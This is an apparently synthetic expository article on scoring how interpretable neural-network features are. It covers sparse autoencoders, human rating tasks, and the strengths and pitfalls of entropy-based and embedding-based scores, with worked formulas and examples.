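# Automated Scoring of Feature Interpretability Without Human Judges

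## What is being scored, and how people scored it first

Automated scoring of feature interpretability uses computer programs to estimate how easily a person could understand the individual parts of a neural network. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain how trained networks work internally. Researchers break a network's activity into small parts and look for parts that each stand for one recognisable thing, such as a bridge, a programming error or Arabic writing. They can inspect a few hundred parts themselves, but current methods yield millions, so programs now do most of the rating.

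### Tokens, neurons and features

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. For each token, every layer of the network computes a long list of numbers called activations, and each position in the list is a neuron. Many neurons respond to more than one concept. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and call one that responds to a single concept monosemantic. A likely cause of polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over a combination of neurons.

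A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to undo the mixing. It is a small second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. One half, the encoder, turns an activation vector $x$ into a much longer list of numbers $f_i(x)$, nearly all of them zero. The other half, the decoder, rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum:

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $b$ is a constant offset and each $d_i$ is a fixed direction. Training penalises both reconstruction error and the total size of the $f_i(x)$, which pushes the SAE to rebuild each vector from only a few directions. Each direction is a feature, and $f_i(x)$ is that feature's activation on the token. Papers often call features "latents". The same scores apply to neurons, since a neuron's activation also varies with the input. Training doesn't reward features for making sense to a person, so somebody has to check afterwards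 whether they do.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs with roughly 1, 4 and 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized production model. One feature of the largest SAE is most active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. Its activating examples, the stretches of text on which it is active, include these fragments:

- "if we were going to see the Golden Gate Bridge before sunset"
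- "the Golden Gate bridge was protected at all times by a vigilant"
- "compared to the Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco, US"

The feature is also active on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several other languages, and on pictures of the bridge. A non-activating example is any text on which the feature's activation is zero. Weak activations fall in between and are less specific to the bridge, occurring on other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges, and various monuments.

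### Four meanings of "interpretable"

Most people would call the Golden Gate feature interpretable, but they could mean at least four different things by it.

In the least demanding sense, a feature is interpretable if its activating examples share a theme. Paulo and Belrose (2025) use roughly this definition in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*. They call a feature interpretable if a person can grasp it intuitively and so tell activating examples from non-activating ones, though the person need not say what the theme is.

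People who recognise a feature's theme may still be unable to put it into words. For example, a feature in an image classifier might respond to a graphical pattern that viewers recognise at once but cannot name. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, give such patterns as one reason to doubt that every neuron has a single correct description.

A description can also sound right and still predict badly. "Mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge" predicts well if text that activates the feature mentions the bridge (specificity) and text that mentions the bridge activates the feature (sensitivity). A feature can be high in one and lower in the other. Bricken and colleagues studied a feature with high specificity for Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens that activate the feature. Yet the feature is inactive on the common Arabic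 prefix "al-", which activates a different feature instead. Specificity is easier to measure than sensitivity. Templeton and colleagues had a language model grade about a thousand activations of each of four features from 0 (the description is irrelevant to the text) to 3 (it cleanly identifies the text), but they reported more trouble measuring sensitivity at scale, because it is hard to generate text about a concept in an unbiased way.

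Last, a feature may or may not matter to the network's computation. An SAE is trained only on activations, so, as Bricken and colleagues point out, a feature could in principle reflect a pattern in the training text that the network never uses. Researchers test for this by changing the feature's value and observing the output. When Templeton and colleagues held the Golden Gate feature at ten times its maximum, Claude began to identify itself as the bridge. When they raised a feature that responds to bugs in code, the model produced an error message for code that had no bug.

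A score usually measures only one of these properties. SAEBench, a set of benchmarks for SAEs, has a language model describe a feature from examples and then predict which unseen sequences activate it. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) defines the score as the share of correct predictions. A feature with an obvious theme can therefore score lower because the model described it clumsily, but it loses nothing if the network ignores it. Some researchers rate the properties separately. For *From Input to Output* (2026), two researchers rated 40 features on two five-point scales, one for how well an interpretation fits the inputs and one for how well it fits the effect on the output.

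### The tasks people did

The most direct method is to have a person examine a feature and score it with a rubric. In Bricken and colleagues' version, the rater first forms an interpretation of the feature. The rater then gives 0–3 points for confidence in the interpretation, 0–5 for how well the strongly activating tokens fit it, 0–3 for how well the feature's effects on the model's next-token predictions fit it, and 0–3 for how specific it is. The rater can add one point if some of the prediction effects don't fit but are clearly weaker than the ones that do. The maximum score is 14.

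Many polysemantic neurons look monosemantic at their strongest activations but not at weaker ones, so the researchers divided each feature's activation range into 11 evenly spaced intervals and had the intervals scored separately. The median score was 12 for SAE features and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that the rater could not form a hypothesis. The gap is large enough to remain despite considerable noise in the scores, but one rater scored all 412 intervals, which came from 162 features and neurons. He was an author of the paper, though he did not know which items were neurons. The rubric also combines several meanings of "interpretable" into one score, so a feature can get 11 points without having any sensible effect on the output.

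Intruder tests ask people to find a planted word, so their answers can be marked right or wrong, unlike opinions about how interpretable something is. The task comes from work on topic models, statistical programs that sort the vocabulary of a document collection into "topics". Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009), in *Reading Tea Leaves*, took the five most probable words of a topic and added a sixth that was improbable in that topic but probable in another, so that it would not stand out merely for being rare. People then picked the word that didn't belong. In the set dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow, nearly everyone picks apple. The topic's score is the share of people who find the planted word, and guessing gives one in six. Eight workers did each job of ten such puzzles, for 7 to 15 cents a job. One topic included "taxis" among words such as "legislation" and "republican". Seven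 of the eight workers chose "taxis" instead of the real intruder, so the topic rightly received a low score. The study also found that topic models that predicted unseen documents better often had topics that made less sense to readers, so human judgments were needed to measure interpretability.

Paulo and Belrose adapted the task to SAE features, using 32-token snippets instead of single words. The evaluator sees four snippets that activate the feature and one intruder that activates other features but not this one, so random guessing is right 20% of the time. Marks show which tokens are active in the four examples. The intruder has the same kind of marks on random tokens, so the presence of marks doesn't identify it. Paulo and Belrose did the task themselves on 56 features and were right 65% of the time.

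For image models, the usual task is to choose between two images. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, showed participants nine reference images that strongly activate a unit (a neuron or a similar component) and nine that activate it least. Participants also saw two new images and had to say which one activates the unit more. Thirty people judged each unit after practice rounds, and a few very easy trials were included to identify people who weren't paying attention. The score is the share of correct answers, and guessing would give 0.5. Participants don't have to name what the images have in common, so this task, like the intruder task, tests only for a shared theme. Scores were about 0.8 for all nine models when the reference images were natural, but the new images had the most extreme activations available,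 and accuracy dropped sharply when the researchers chose less extreme ones.

People have also done the describe-and-predict task by hand. For *C2R* (2026), three annotators worked through 30 features and each made 450 predictions about whether a feature would be active.

### What it costs to ask people

The two-image study gathered more than 130,000 responses on 767 units. A 2024 follow-up, *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel), puts the cost of that work at 12,000 dollars or more, about 16 dollars a unit. The largest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet has around 12 million features, excluding the 65% that never activated on a sample of ten million tokens. Rating each of those 12 million once, at 16 dollars each, would cost over 180 million dollars.

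Stricter tests cost more to run. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) estimated that checking one description of one neuron against every image in a dataset, with three raters per image, would cost about $600, and that a full comparison of methods would cost $108,000. They reduced the total to $720 by choosing the most informative images and combining the ratings statistically, but that is still about $4 per description. Their raters were also wrong about 13% of the time, which distorts the results when a concept is rare. If 10 images in 1,000 show a lizard, such raters will correctly mark about 9 of them and wrongly mark about 129 others.

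Automated scores come in four kinds. Entropy scores measure how widely a feature's activation spreads over different tokens or labels. Embedding scores use a separate model to turn the activating examples into vectors and measure how similar the vectors are. Explanation-based scores measure how well a written description lets a language model predict the feature's activity. In direct judging, a language model looks at the examples and does the task a human judge would do, such as finding the intruder. In their usual form, none of these scores test whether the network uses the feature.

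### Deciles, hit rates and correlation

Deciles are ten equal-sized groups made by ranking a feature's activating examples by strength and splitting them in order. If a feature is active on 100 snippets, the ten strongest form the top decile. Bricken and colleagues instead used intervals that divide the range of strengths into equal parts. Suppose 95 of the 100 snippets have strengths below 1 and only one reaches 10. The top decile holds ten snippets, half of them weak, while the top interval may hold just one. The choice of decile affects the result. In Paulo and Belrose's intruder task, human accuracy was 65% overall and 78% on the highest deciles.

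Oikarinen, Yan and Weng illustrate yes-or-no predictions with a neuron that responds to pets. Six images show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and the neuron is active on the first three. Recall is the share of activating images that a description covers. Precision is the share of the images it covers that are activating. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of non-activating images that the description correctly excludes.

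| Description | Recall | Precision | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.67 |
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.83 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

For a neuron that responds to pets, the description "animal" scores as well as "pet" on recall, and "cat" scores as well as "pet" on precision. Many crowd studies show raters only a neuron's strongest images and ask whether a description fits. This measures only recall, so these studies can't detect descriptions that are too broad.

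Plain accuracy is misleading for rare features, so balanced accuracy is used instead. If a feature is active on 10 snippets in 1,000, the prediction "never active" is 99% accurate. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on active snippets (here 0) and on inactive snippets (here 1), so this prediction scores 0.5, the same as guessing.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, applies when the predictions are graded. It is the chance that a randomly chosen activating example gets a higher predicted value than a randomly chosen non-activating one, with ties counting half. If two activating examples get 0.9 and 0.6, and two non-activating ones get 0.7 and 0.2, there are four ways to pair an activating example with a non-activating one. Three of those pairs are in the right order (only 0.6 against 0.7 is wrong), so the AUROC is 0.75. As before, guessing gives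 0.5.

Correlation measures how closely two lists of numbers move together, from −1 through 0 (no relation) to 1. Pearson correlation uses the values themselves:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)(p_i-\bar p)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2\,\sum_i (p_i-\bar p)^2}}$$

where $a_i$ are the true activations, $p_i$ the predicted ones, and a bar marks an average. Spearman correlation applies the same formula to ranks. For true activations of 1, 2, 3 and 10 and predictions of 1, 2, 3 and 4, Spearman gives a perfect 1, because the order is right, and Pearson gives 0.89, because the prediction misses how far the last value stands out. Researchers also use correlation to compare a list of automated scores with a list of human scores for the same features.

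These measures can disagree widely about the same description. Suppose a description of the earlier feature, which is active on 10 snippets in 1,000, covers those 10 and 10 others. Half of its positive predictions are wrong, and Pearson correlation falls to 0.70. Balanced accuracy and AUROC are still 0.995, because ten mistakes are a small share of the 990 non-activating snippets. Oikarinen and colleagues ran a similar check on real neurons in image and language models, doubling the number of inputs that a correct description supposedly covers. Pearson correlation dropped noticeably for 99.9% of neurons, AUROC for 59% and balanced accuracy for 54%. Spearman correlation dropped noticeably for only 49%, because most inputs neither contain the concept nor activate the neuron, and their ranks dominate the result. A high AUROC or balanced accuracy for a rare feature is therefore weak evidence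 that the description is narrow enough.

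## Measuring how many different tokens a feature responds to

Some features are active on a single token and others on hundreds. *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (2026) trained SAEs on a model of patient records, whose tokens represent laboratory tests, medicines, diagnoses and other items. In the earliest layer, 45.7% of the features were active on only one kind of token. By layer 6, the average feature was active on about 30 kinds. An entropy score measures how widely a feature's activations are spread across tokens, and a program can calculate it by adding up activations.

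### Calculating the entropy

The program runs a collection of text through the model and the SAE and records the feature's activation at every position. It then adds up the activation separately for each token in the vocabulary, so 200 occurrences of "bridge" produce one total. Dividing a token's total by the sum of all the totals gives that token's share, $p$. The entropy, in bits, is

$$H = -\sum_v p(v)\,\log_2 p(v)$$

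where $v$ runs over the tokens on which the feature is active.

Suppose a feature is active at four places in a text: on "red" with strength 3, on "red" again with strength 1, on "blue" with strength 2 and on "green" with strength 2. The totals are 4, 2 and 2, so the shares are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and

$$H = 0.5 \times 1 + 0.25 \times 2 + 0.25 \times 2 = 1.5 \text{ bits}$$

Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives the effective number of tokens, which is how many equally active tokens would produce the same entropy. Here it is $2^{1.5}$, or about 2.8. It is slightly less than 3 because "red" has more than an equal share.

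*Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models* (2022) applies the same formula to the units of a network. It states that entropy is zero when one category has the entire share and reaches its maximum, the logarithm of $n$, when $n$ categories have equal shares.

Image labels can take the place of tokens. Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation*, trained an SAE on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. For each feature, they collected the images that activated it most, added up the activation for each label, and calculated the entropy of each label's share of the total. A feature scores zero if all its top images have the same label.

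### Choices that change the result

Papers often calculate "token entropy" differently. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) counts how often a feature is active on each token and ignores activation strength. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) weights by activation strength, as in the example above.

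Counting activations and weighting them by strength can give very different results. Suppose a feature activates twice on "bridge", with strength 10 each time, and once on each of 20 other tokens, with strength 0.5. With counting, "bridge" accounts for 2 of 22 activations, and the entropy is 4.4 bits, or about 21 effective tokens. With weighting, "bridge" accounts for two thirds of the total, and the entropy is 2.4 bits, or about 5 effective tokens. Counting is more suitable for finding everything that activates the feature, including weak and possibly accidental activations, while weighting is more suitable when mainly the strong ones matter.

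The choice of examples has a similar effect. Heap and colleagues used only each feature's top activating examples, while Gerasimov and colleagues used every firing in a large held-out text. Using only top examples usually makes a feature look narrower. It would leave out the other landmarks that weakly activate the Golden Gate feature, and can hide a polysemantic feature's second meaning.

The number of examples limits the score. Twenty activating tokens can give at most $\log_2 20$, or 4.3 bits, and only if all twenty are different and have equal weight. A feature that responds equally to 500 tokens has a true entropy of 9.0 bits, but its score from 20 examples can't exceed 4.3. Scores from 20 examples are therefore not comparable with scores from 1,000.

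Comparisons within one study can go wrong in the same way, because a rare feature yields fewer activations from the same text. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026) tested SAEs whose features can each use only a limited number of the model's dimensions. Some features closely matched a feature of a standard SAE, and others had no match. In one version, the median entropy over 128,000 tokens was 10.3 bits for matched features and 7.9 bits for unmatched ones. But the median matched feature was active on 32.5% of the text, while the median unmatched feature was active on only 0.86%, or about 1,100 tokens, which limited its entropy to at most 10.1 bits. At least part of the gap may therefore come from frequency. The comparison also included only 20 matched features. Drawing the same number of activations for every feature before calculating the entropy would give them all the same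 upper limit.

Some researchers divide by the maximum to get a value between 0 and 1. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) does this for the spread of a feature's activity over a model's layers, so that models with different numbers of layers can be compared. For tokens, it is less clear what the maximum should be. A maximum based on a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens is 15.6 bits, which gives the red, blue and green feature a score of 0.10. A maximum based on only the three tokens that activated the feature gives it a score of 0.95. The second score measures how evenly the activation is divided among the tokens, but not how many tokens there were.

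The entropy of the text itself is a more useful reference point, because a feature active at random positions would score about the same, given enough activations. In Mendoza-Smith's data, it was in the low double digits. A feature with 8 bits, or 256 effective tokens, responds to many tokens, but still many fewer than a randomly active feature would.

The base of the logarithm and the choice of text also need checking. Many papers use the natural logarithm, which gives the entropy in nats (one nat is 1.44 bits), so the effective number is $e^H$. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) reports entropy alongside a score for how concentrated a feature's activation is on a few tokens. For the same model and layer, this concentration was generally lower on one of the paper's two datasets than on the other.

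### Entropy over the tokens a feature promotes

The scores so far describe a feature's inputs. A similar score describes its outputs. A language model ends by multiplying its internal vector by a large matrix, the unembedding $W_U$, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score called a logit. The higher a token's logit, the more likely the model is to produce it next. Multiplying a feature's direction $d_i$ by the same matrix shows which tokens the feature promotes:

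$$s = \mathrm{Norm}(d_i)\,W_U$$

Here Norm is the model's last rescaling step, and $s$ contains one number per token. The calculation uses only the weights of the model and the SAE, so it needs no text.

In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026), Liu and Deng tried 23 ways of scoring these lists of promoted tokens. Besides several versions of entropy, they included the share of tokens that begin with a space, the consistency of capital letters and the variety of word endings. Many of the 23 rose and fell together, so Liu and Deng kept three:

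- Levenshtein similarity compares the spelling of the ten most promoted tokens. For each pair, it takes the number of single-character edits that turn one token into the other, divides by the length of the longer token and subtracts the result from 1. "http" and "https" score 0.8, and "cold" and "ice" score 0.
- Cosine similarity compares the vectors that the model itself uses for those ten tokens. It can be high for "cold" and "ice", which have related meanings but different spellings.
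- Top-100 entropy takes the 100 most promoted tokens, turns their scores into shares with $p_j = e^{s_j} / \sum_k e^{s_k}$, and calculates the entropy in nats. It is low when the feature strongly favours one or a few tokens.

Liu and Deng call a feature "semantic" if it passes a cut-off on all three. One such feature, from Google's Gemma-2-9B model, promotes "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice", "chilled" and similar words, and has an entropy of 0.08.

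The three scores agree only moderately. In Gemma-2-9B, their pairwise Spearman correlations, averaged over layers and ignoring sign, were between 0.53 and 0.69. The squares of these correlations suggest that one score accounts for roughly 30 to 50% of the variation in another's ranking. When a feature strongly promotes one token, the next nine tokens in its ranking can be unrelated, and a feature that promotes 50 animal names equally will have high entropy even though the names are related.

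Output-side entropy depends on the scale of the scores, a weakness the token-counting version lacks. Suppose one token scores 7 points above 99 others that all have the same score. The entropy is 0.67 nats. Dividing every score by 100 would keep the tokens in the same order but raise the entropy to 4.605 nats, which equals the maximum for 100 tokens to three decimals.

An output-side entropy has little meaning outside the model and method that produced it. Liu and Deng set each cut-off at the median of one chosen layer. For promoted tokens, the entropy cut-off was 0.55 nats in Gemma-2-9B and 2.91 nats in Llama-3.1-8B, or 1.7 and 18 effective tokens. When they ran the analysis on the input side, multiplying the encoder's direction by the matrix of input tokens, the cut-offs were between 4.598 and 4.605. These are almost at the maximum, so tiny differences decided whether a feature passed the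 entropy test.

Because the cut-offs are medians, the share of features that pass also depends largely on the choice of cut-off. In the Gemma models, it averaged about a quarter across layers. When Liu and Deng moved the cut-offs from the 25th to the 75th percentile, the share in Gemma-2-9B fell from 50.5% to 10%. The pattern across layers depended less on the cut-offs. In Llama, almost no features in the early layers passed on the output side, but more than half did in the last layer. On the input side, many features passed in the early layers and hardly any did after the first third of the model. An early feature can thus recognise a particular token without promoting any particular token, and a researcher who used only output-side entropy would wrongly dismiss it.

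Liu and Deng checked their classification in two ways. First, they showed a language model the five most promoted tokens of each feature and asked whether the tokens shared one meaning. The model's answers matched the classification about 92% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.83, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They included only features that had passed all three criteria or failed all three, which made agreement easier. The model also saw the same token lists that the criteria score, so its agreement is weak evidence that the features make sense in actual text.

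Liu and Deng then checked the model's behaviour by setting a semantic feature to zero where it was most active in a text and measuring the change in the logit of the token it promotes most. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1, depending on the layer. When they removed a non-semantic feature of similar size at the same position, it was at most 0.13. This is good evidence that the promoted tokens reflect the feature's effect on the model's output, which an entropy over activating tokens cannot show.

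### A low score means a narrow feature

Entropy measures how narrow a feature is. Low entropy doesn't show that a feature is monosemantic, because the formula ignores what the tokens mean. A feature that is equally active on "taxis" and "bishop" has an entropy of only 1 bit. A feature for the idea of apologising, spread evenly over 64 words and parts of phrases, has an entropy of 6 bits, yet most people would find it far easier to understand. The formula also treats spelling variants of one word as different tokens.

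Clinical features can respond to many different tokens but few themes. The average layer-6 feature was active on 30 kinds of token, but the average entropy over categories such as medicines and diagnoses was only 0.43 nats, equivalent to about 1.5 categories. Most features with many tokens therefore stayed largely within one category. The categories are very broad, though, so a feature that responds to 30 unrelated medicines would also have low entropy.

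Labels have the same problem. ImageNet, the photograph collection that Lim and colleagues used, divides dogs into more than a hundred breeds. A feature that responds equally to 100 of them would have an entropy of 6.6 bits, even though "dogs" describes it perfectly. Lim and colleagues found that, among interpretable features, low entropy tended to indicate a specific class and high entropy a shared style. But many rarely and weakly active features also had high entropy, and those were uninterpretable. The researchers had to look at the images to tell them apart from the style features. They also used the standard deviation of the label numbers, since ImageNet organises its labels by meaning and a small deviation suggests related classes.

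Researchers disagree on whether high or low token entropy is better. Mendoza-Smith introduces it as a stand-in for monosemanticity, which would make low values desirable, but also takes the unmatched features' 8 bits as reassurance that single rare tokens do not drive them. Heap and colleagues treat high entropy as a rough sign of abstraction. In their trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things, and it tended to be lower in models with random weights. They add that it is "not a direct measure" of abstractness.

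Gerasimov and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that features with similar entropy can differ in kind. They trained 96 SAEs on the same activations from GPT-2, a small language model, changing only the random starting values. They called a feature stable if a close match appeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and unstable if one appeared in at most 5%. Both groups contained a cluster of low-entropy features and a cluster of high-entropy features, but the contents differed:

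| | Low entropy | High entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Stable features | single words and close synonyms | broader concepts that many words can express |
| Unstable features | punctuation and formatting | short fragments of words |

A language model's descriptions of the features separated stable from unstable ones much better. Among features whose descriptions predicted activity reasonably well, the word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of descriptions of unstable features and 11.3% of descriptions of stable ones. The word "phrase" appeared in 4.1% of the unstable group's descriptions and 32.0% of the stable group's. Given only the descriptions of 100 new features, half of them stable, GPT-5 classified 88% correctly. Removing a set of stable features damaged the studied model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Selecting only low-entropy features would keep the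 punctuation detectors but discard the features that represent broad concepts.

### Where entropy is useful

One pass over a text gives the totals needed to compute entropy for every feature in an SAE. The rest is simple arithmetic, so scoring a million features takes little more compute than scoring a thousand. Two people who use the same text, model, SAE and settings will also get the same entropy, whereas a score that relies on a second language model can change with that model's prompt or version.

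This measure is most reliable for finding features that depend on one or a few tokens, because a low value directly indicates that dependence. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* uses its scores this way to test features that seem to respond to reasoning. Depending on the model, layer and dataset, between 30% and 78% of the top-ranked candidates had a token concentration above 0.5. Such features may be responding to particular words that are common in reasoning, so they need further testing before anyone calls them reasoning features.

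Single-token features also aren't a representative sample of what a model has learned. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) examined the first layer of the smallest GPT-2 model and ranked tokens by how common they are. Of the single-token features, 66.5% responded to tokens ranked between 1,000 and 10,000, compared with 26.7% of the features it classes as polysemantic. Only 5.7% of the single-token features responded to the thousand most common tokens, which include most function words. Selecting features by low entropy would therefore favour moderately common tokens and leave out much of what the model represents about very common and very rare ones.

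## Measuring how alike a feature's examples are

An entropy score treats "taxi" and "cab" as no more alike than "taxi" and "bishop". Embedding scores are meant to reflect meaning. They use an encoder, a separate model that gives similar texts or images similar vectors, called embeddings.

### The basic calculation

A program collects some of a feature's activating examples, runs each through the encoder and compares the embeddings two at a time. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

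$$\cos(e_i, e_j) = \frac{e_i \cdot e_j}{\lVert e_i\rVert\,\lVert e_j\rVert}$$

It is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The simplest score is the average over all pairs of the $n$ examples:

$$S = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} \cos(e_i, e_j)$$

Twenty examples make 190 pairs, and nobody has to describe the feature.

### The MonoSemanticity score

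Twenty examples may be all the activations of a rare feature but only a tiny part of a common one. To avoid choosing a number, Pach, Karthik and colleagues, in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, use every image in a large collection and give more weight to pairs in which both images activate the feature strongly. They first rescale the feature's activations $a_n$ to run from 0 to 1:

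$$\tilde a_n = \frac{a_n - \min a}{\max a - \min a}$$

The MonoSemanticity score is then a weighted average of the similarities $s_{nm}$:

$$\mathrm{MS} = \frac{\sum_{n<m} \tilde a_n \tilde a_m\, s_{nm}}{\sum_{n<m} \tilde a_n \tilde a_m}$$

Suppose three images have rescaled activations of 1, 0.5 and 0.2. The similarity is 0.8 between the first two, 0.2 between the first and third, and 0.3 between the second and third. The weights are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, so the score is 0.47 / 0.8, or 0.59. A plain average would be 0.43.

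Anyone implementing the score should check which version of the formula they have. The 2025 preprint of *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* sums over ordered pairs and divides by their number, $N(N-1)$, instead of by the total weight. Consider a feature that is fully active on 50 of 50,000 images and inactive on the rest, and suppose the 50 have identical embeddings. Its score should be 1, but the preprint's formula gives

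$$\frac{50 \times 49}{50{,}000 \times 49{,}999} \approx 0.000001$$

The preprint reports scores of up to 1.00, but its formula could give that score only if nearly every image in the collection activated the feature fully and had the same embedding. The formula in the published paper divides by the total weight, and the top scores are the same, so the mistake was almost certainly in the preprint's printed formula, not the results.

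Comparing all pairs is slow, since 50,000 images make 1.25 billion of them. Nasiri-Sarvi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *MonoLoss*, found a way to get exactly the same score in one pass. If $h_n$ is the embedding of image $n$, scaled to length 1, then

$$\sum_{n<m} \tilde a_n \tilde a_m s_{nm} = \tfrac12\Big(\big\lVert \textstyle\sum_n \tilde a_n h_n \big\rVert^2 - \sum_n \tilde a_n^2\Big)$$

$$\sum_{n<m} \tilde a_n \tilde a_m = \tfrac12\Big(\big(\textstyle\sum_n \tilde a_n\big)^2 - \sum_n \tilde a_n^2\Big)$$

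Squaring a sum produces the product of every pair twice and the product of every item with itself once. Subtracting each item's product with itself and halving the remainder gives the sum over pairs. For 50,000 images, this reduced the time from 18.8 minutes to 0.9 seconds. The same shortcut works for the plain average, with every weight set to 1.

High scores from very wide SAEs may be due to chance. In one SAE with 64 times as many features as the layer had neurons, the best feature scored 1.00 and the worst −0.12, but the average was only 0.13. A score of 1.00 means that the embeddings are practically identical. The extreme scores probably come from features that are active on only a few images. With two active images, the score is the similarity of a single pair, which can be very high or very low by chance. It is sensible to require a minimum number of active images and to report how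 many features fall below it.

The score is also a poor way to compare SAE features with neurons. Pach and colleagues report that the best neuron in every CLIP layer they tested scored 0.01, while the best SAE features scored between 0.57 and 1.00. Much of this gap could come from the rescaling. An SAE feature is at zero on most images, so those images get no weight. A neuron's activations usually fall on both sides of a middle value, so a typical image might get a rescaled activation of 0.5. Suppose a neuron's rescaled activation is 1 on 50 identical images and 0.5 on the other 49,950. The pairs among the 50 account for about four millionths of the total weight, so the score is practically the average similarity of the whole collection.

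The neurons' scores fit this explanation. In the preprint, they average 0.0135 in every layer, with a standard deviation of at most 0.0004, and it would be very surprising if all those neurons were equally interpretable. A fairer comparison would use only the images that activate each neuron or feature most.

### The Machine Interpretability Score

Zimmermann and colleagues automated their two-image test by replacing the person with a program that picks which new image activates the unit more. The program compares the images using DreamSim, a similarity measure that its developers tuned to human judgments of how alike images are.

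Call the strongly activating reference images $E^+$ and the least activating ones $E^-$. The new images, or queries, are $q^+$ and $q^-$. Let $s(q,E)$ be the average similarity of a query to a set of references. The program calculates how much closer each query is to the strongly activating set:

$$\Delta_+ = s(q^+,E^+) - s(q^+,E^-)$$

$$\Delta_- = s(q^-,E^+) - s(q^-,E^-)$$

The difference between the two becomes a probability of choosing correctly:

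$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(\Delta_+ - \Delta_-)}}$$

The Machine Interpretability Score is the average of $p$ over 20 such tasks, not the share of correct choices. If $q^+$ is always only slightly closer to $E^+$ than $q^-$ is, the score is barely above 0.5 even though every choice is correct.

The constant $\alpha$ sets how quickly the probability rises. Zimmermann and colleagues give its value as 0.16, which they chose using 5% of the units with human scores so that the automated scores would cover about the same range as the human ones. That value doesn't fit the formula. DreamSim similarity is a cosine, so $\Delta_+ - \Delta_-$ can't exceed 4, and multiplying 4 by 0.16 gives a probability of only 0.65, but the most interpretable units they selected averaged 0.99. The program probably divides by 0.16 instead of multiplying. For example, if the similarities are 0.6 and 0.2 for $q^+$, and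 0.25 and 0.35 for $q^-$, the difference is 0.5. Dividing it by 0.16 gives a probability of 0.96, while multiplying gives 0.52.

The automated test made it possible to score more than 70 million units in 835 image models. It is less suited to SAE features. A neuron's least activating images can have something recognisable in common, and this can raise its score above 0.5 even when its most activating images have little in common. An SAE feature is at zero on most images, so its "least activating" images are an arbitrary selection.

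### Example embedding scoring for text

Paulo and Belrose adapted the two-image test to text. They take a set of activating passages $E^+$, a set of non-activating passages $E^-$ and one further passage of each kind as queries. For each query, they calculate how much closer it is to its own kind:

$$\Delta_+ = \frac1N\Big(\sum_{e\in E^+}\cos(q^+,e) - \sum_{e\in E^-}\cos(q^+,e)\Big)$$

$$\Delta_- = \frac1N\Big(\sum_{e\in E^-}\cos(q^-,e) - \sum_{e\in E^+}\cos(q^-,e)\Big)$$

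Here $\Delta_-$ is positive when the non-activating query is closer to the non-activating passages, so its sign is the opposite of that in the image test. Reversing the sign puts both kinds of query on one scale of closeness to the activating passages, and a program can then calculate the AUROC over many draws. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so no constant like $\alpha$ is needed.

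All the activating passages in one test come from the same decile, so the score can show whether a feature's weak activations are as consistent as its strong ones. The encoder, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, has only 22 million parameters, so the method takes far less compute than asking a large language model to judge the passages.

### Two tight groups or one loose theme

An average can hide the very thing that a monosemanticity score should detect. Suppose ten images activate a feature, five of parrots and five of staplers. Similarity is 0.8 within each group and 0.1 across the groups. There are 20 pairs within groups and 25 across them, so the average is

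$$\frac{20 \times 0.8 + 25 \times 0.1}{45} = 0.41$$

Another feature activates on ten images that share a loose theme, such as things people take to the beach. Every pair has a similarity of 0.4, so the feature's average is 0.40, slightly below the polysemantic feature's score.

Two-choice tests don't solve this. Suppose similarity to unrelated images is 0.1 for both features. A new parrot picture has an average similarity of 0.45 to the mixed reference set, while a new beach picture has a similarity of 0.4 to the other beach pictures. If the program divides by 0.16, the Machine Interpretability Score is 0.90 for the parrot and stapler feature and 0.87 for the beach feature.

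Clustering can distinguish the two cases. A program can sort the ten embeddings into two clusters with a standard method such as k-means, then average the similarities within and between clusters. For parrots and staplers, the average is 0.8 within clusters and 0.1 between them. For the beach, both averages are 0.4, however the program divides the images.

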